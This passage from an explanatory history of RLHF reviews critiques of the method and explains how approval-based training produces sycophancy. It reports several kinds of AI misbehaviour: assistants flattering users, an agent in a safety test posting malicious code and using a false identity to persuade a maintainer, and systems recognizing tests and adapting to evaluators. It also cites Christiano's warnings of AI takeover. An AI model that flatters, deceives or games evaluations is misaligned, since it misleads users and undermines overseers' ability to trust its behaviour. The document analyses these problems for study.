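Stephen Casper and co-authors published the most comprehensive technical critique later in 2023. It separated problems that better RLHF might solve from fundamental ones that need a different approach. The fundamental problems include that people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and that a single reward function can't represent a society whose members disagree. The co-authors included Anca Dragan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Dorsa Sadigh, who had worked on inverse RL and on robots that learn from people. Histories that leave out those fields don't show that some of the method's best-informed critics had worked in them.

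Casper's group and Christiano agreed on more than the label "critique" suggests. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the Casper paper, quotes Christiano's description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would help researchers work on harder problems. It also calls for developers to disclose more about how they use RLHF so that outsiders can audit their systems.

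Adam Dahlgren Lindström and co-authors argued more broadly in 2024 that the usual goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless conflict with one another, and that a friendly, humanlike style can mislead users about what they are talking to. They also regarded safety as a property of the whole system in which people use a model, including the organizations responsible for it. If so, no amount of training on preferences can make a model safe by itself, though RLHF may still reduce some kinds of harmful output.

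Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the clearest example of a harm that training on approval can encourage. Suppose labelers compare a correct answer that contradicts the user with a wrong answer that agrees. In 70% of cases they can check the facts, and they always choose the correct answer. In the other 30% they choose the agreeable answer four times out of five. Although the correct answer wins 76% of all comparisons (70% + 6%), a reward model that can distinguish the questions labelers can't check will learn to score the agreeable answer about 1.4 points higher on them, because a gap of 1.4 in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to odds of about four to one. Training on those scores then makes the assistant more likely to flatter users on the questions where people have the most trouble catching its mistakes.

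Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found evidence of this in 2023. Five leading assistants gave sycophantic answers, and human preference data tended to favor answers that matched a user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. But the behavior was present before RL began, so RLHF was not its only cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Isbell's chat-room agent had learned from the same kind of feedback in 2001, but it could do little in response to a user's approval beyond starting another word game.

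By November 2026, Christiano was warning of much worse outcomes. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge and people could not stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, attributes to Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton the view that RLHF is a temporary band-aid, because training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people.

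Christiano's example was an AI agent that posted malicious code online during a safety test to complete a challenge. According to Field, it then used a false identity to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable. The agent was trying to complete a task rather than please a labeler, so this is not a straightforward failure of RLHF. Training on automatic checks can also teach a model to pursue a score in this way. The example is better evidence against relying on any single measure of success than against human feedback in particular.

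*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports another of Christiano's concerns, that AI systems can recognize a test and adapt to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. The simulated hand of 2017 had fooled people without any such ability, and a few lines on the screen were enough to expose it. The introduction to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his view that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

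Christiano's warning was consistent with his earlier view of RLHF. In 2023 he had already written that simple versions might fail, and that he had expected this since 2015. He had since changed his view of how soon the failure might matter. By 2026 he had also joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, which gave him some responsibility for governing a technology he had helped develop.

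### What a starting date can show about motive

If RLHF means learning from human comparisons with deep networks, the 2017 paper's citations and announcements make it reasonable to say that concern about alignment motivated it. The claim is much weaker for a history that starts with Isbell in 2001, TAMER in 2009 or preference-based RL in 2011. Christiano and colleagues cite three safety works, Bostrom's 2014 book and two from 2016, all of which appeared too late to have inspired the earlier research. Some earlier researchers may have worried about safety, but they chose to work on making machines easier to teach.

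Lambert's explanations fit both kinds of history. In the textbook, he focuses on the problem the method solves, writing that RLHF "emerged primarily as a method to solve hard-to-specify problems". That description fits Akrour's robots as well as Christiano's. In a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book, he focuses instead on the people who made the method prominent, saying that preferences became central as the alignment community looked for ways to optimize for "human values".

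Accounts of Christiano's role vary in the same way. Patel writes in his introduction that Christiano invented RLHF, but says in the interview that he helped invent it. The forum post on Casper's critique describes the 2017 paper as "prototyping" the method, while the paper's authors claimed only to have scaled up an existing approach. A warning from a method's inventor makes a better story than one from a researcher who scaled it up, but the danger Christiano describes is equally likely either way.

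Four separate questions tend to merge when a history has only one starting point.

| Question | Answer the evidence best supports |
|---|---|
| Why did researchers first train agents on people's judgments? | To let people teach behavior that was hard to program or demonstrate |
| Why did the OpenAI and DeepMind teams scale the method up? | Largely for safety, and also to make deep RL more useful |
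| Why did companies deploy it? | It made models more useful and easier to control at a low cost |
| Does it make AI systems safer? | It reduces some harmful behavior, can encourage flattery, and may not work on systems that people can't evaluate |

Where a method came from, why researchers used it, and whether the result is safe are separate questions, and an answer to one is poor evidence for another. The 2011 papers can't show that the 2017 researchers were insincere about safety, and even if those researchers were sincere, ChatGPT could still be unsafe. The steps of a method don't reveal a motive either, since translation researchers in 2018 used nearly the same steps as OpenAI did a year later, and their purpose was better translations.

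The third answer is the least certain, because companies rarely publish the discussions that lead to a product. Ouyang and colleagues do describe the benefits to customers and the low cost. But the same work could have served both safety and profit, since a chatbot that insults its users is bad for both.

It is also uncertain how much a history's starting date influences readers. Readers of a history that runs from Bostrom's warnings through Atari to ChatGPT may conclude that the chatbot is a product of safety research, and perhaps that it is safer as a result. If the history starts with chat-room agents and search engines instead, they may conclude that ChatGPT is a product of research on usability. Researchers could test these guesses by giving two groups the same description of a model, preceded by a different history for each group, and asking both how much they would trust the model.
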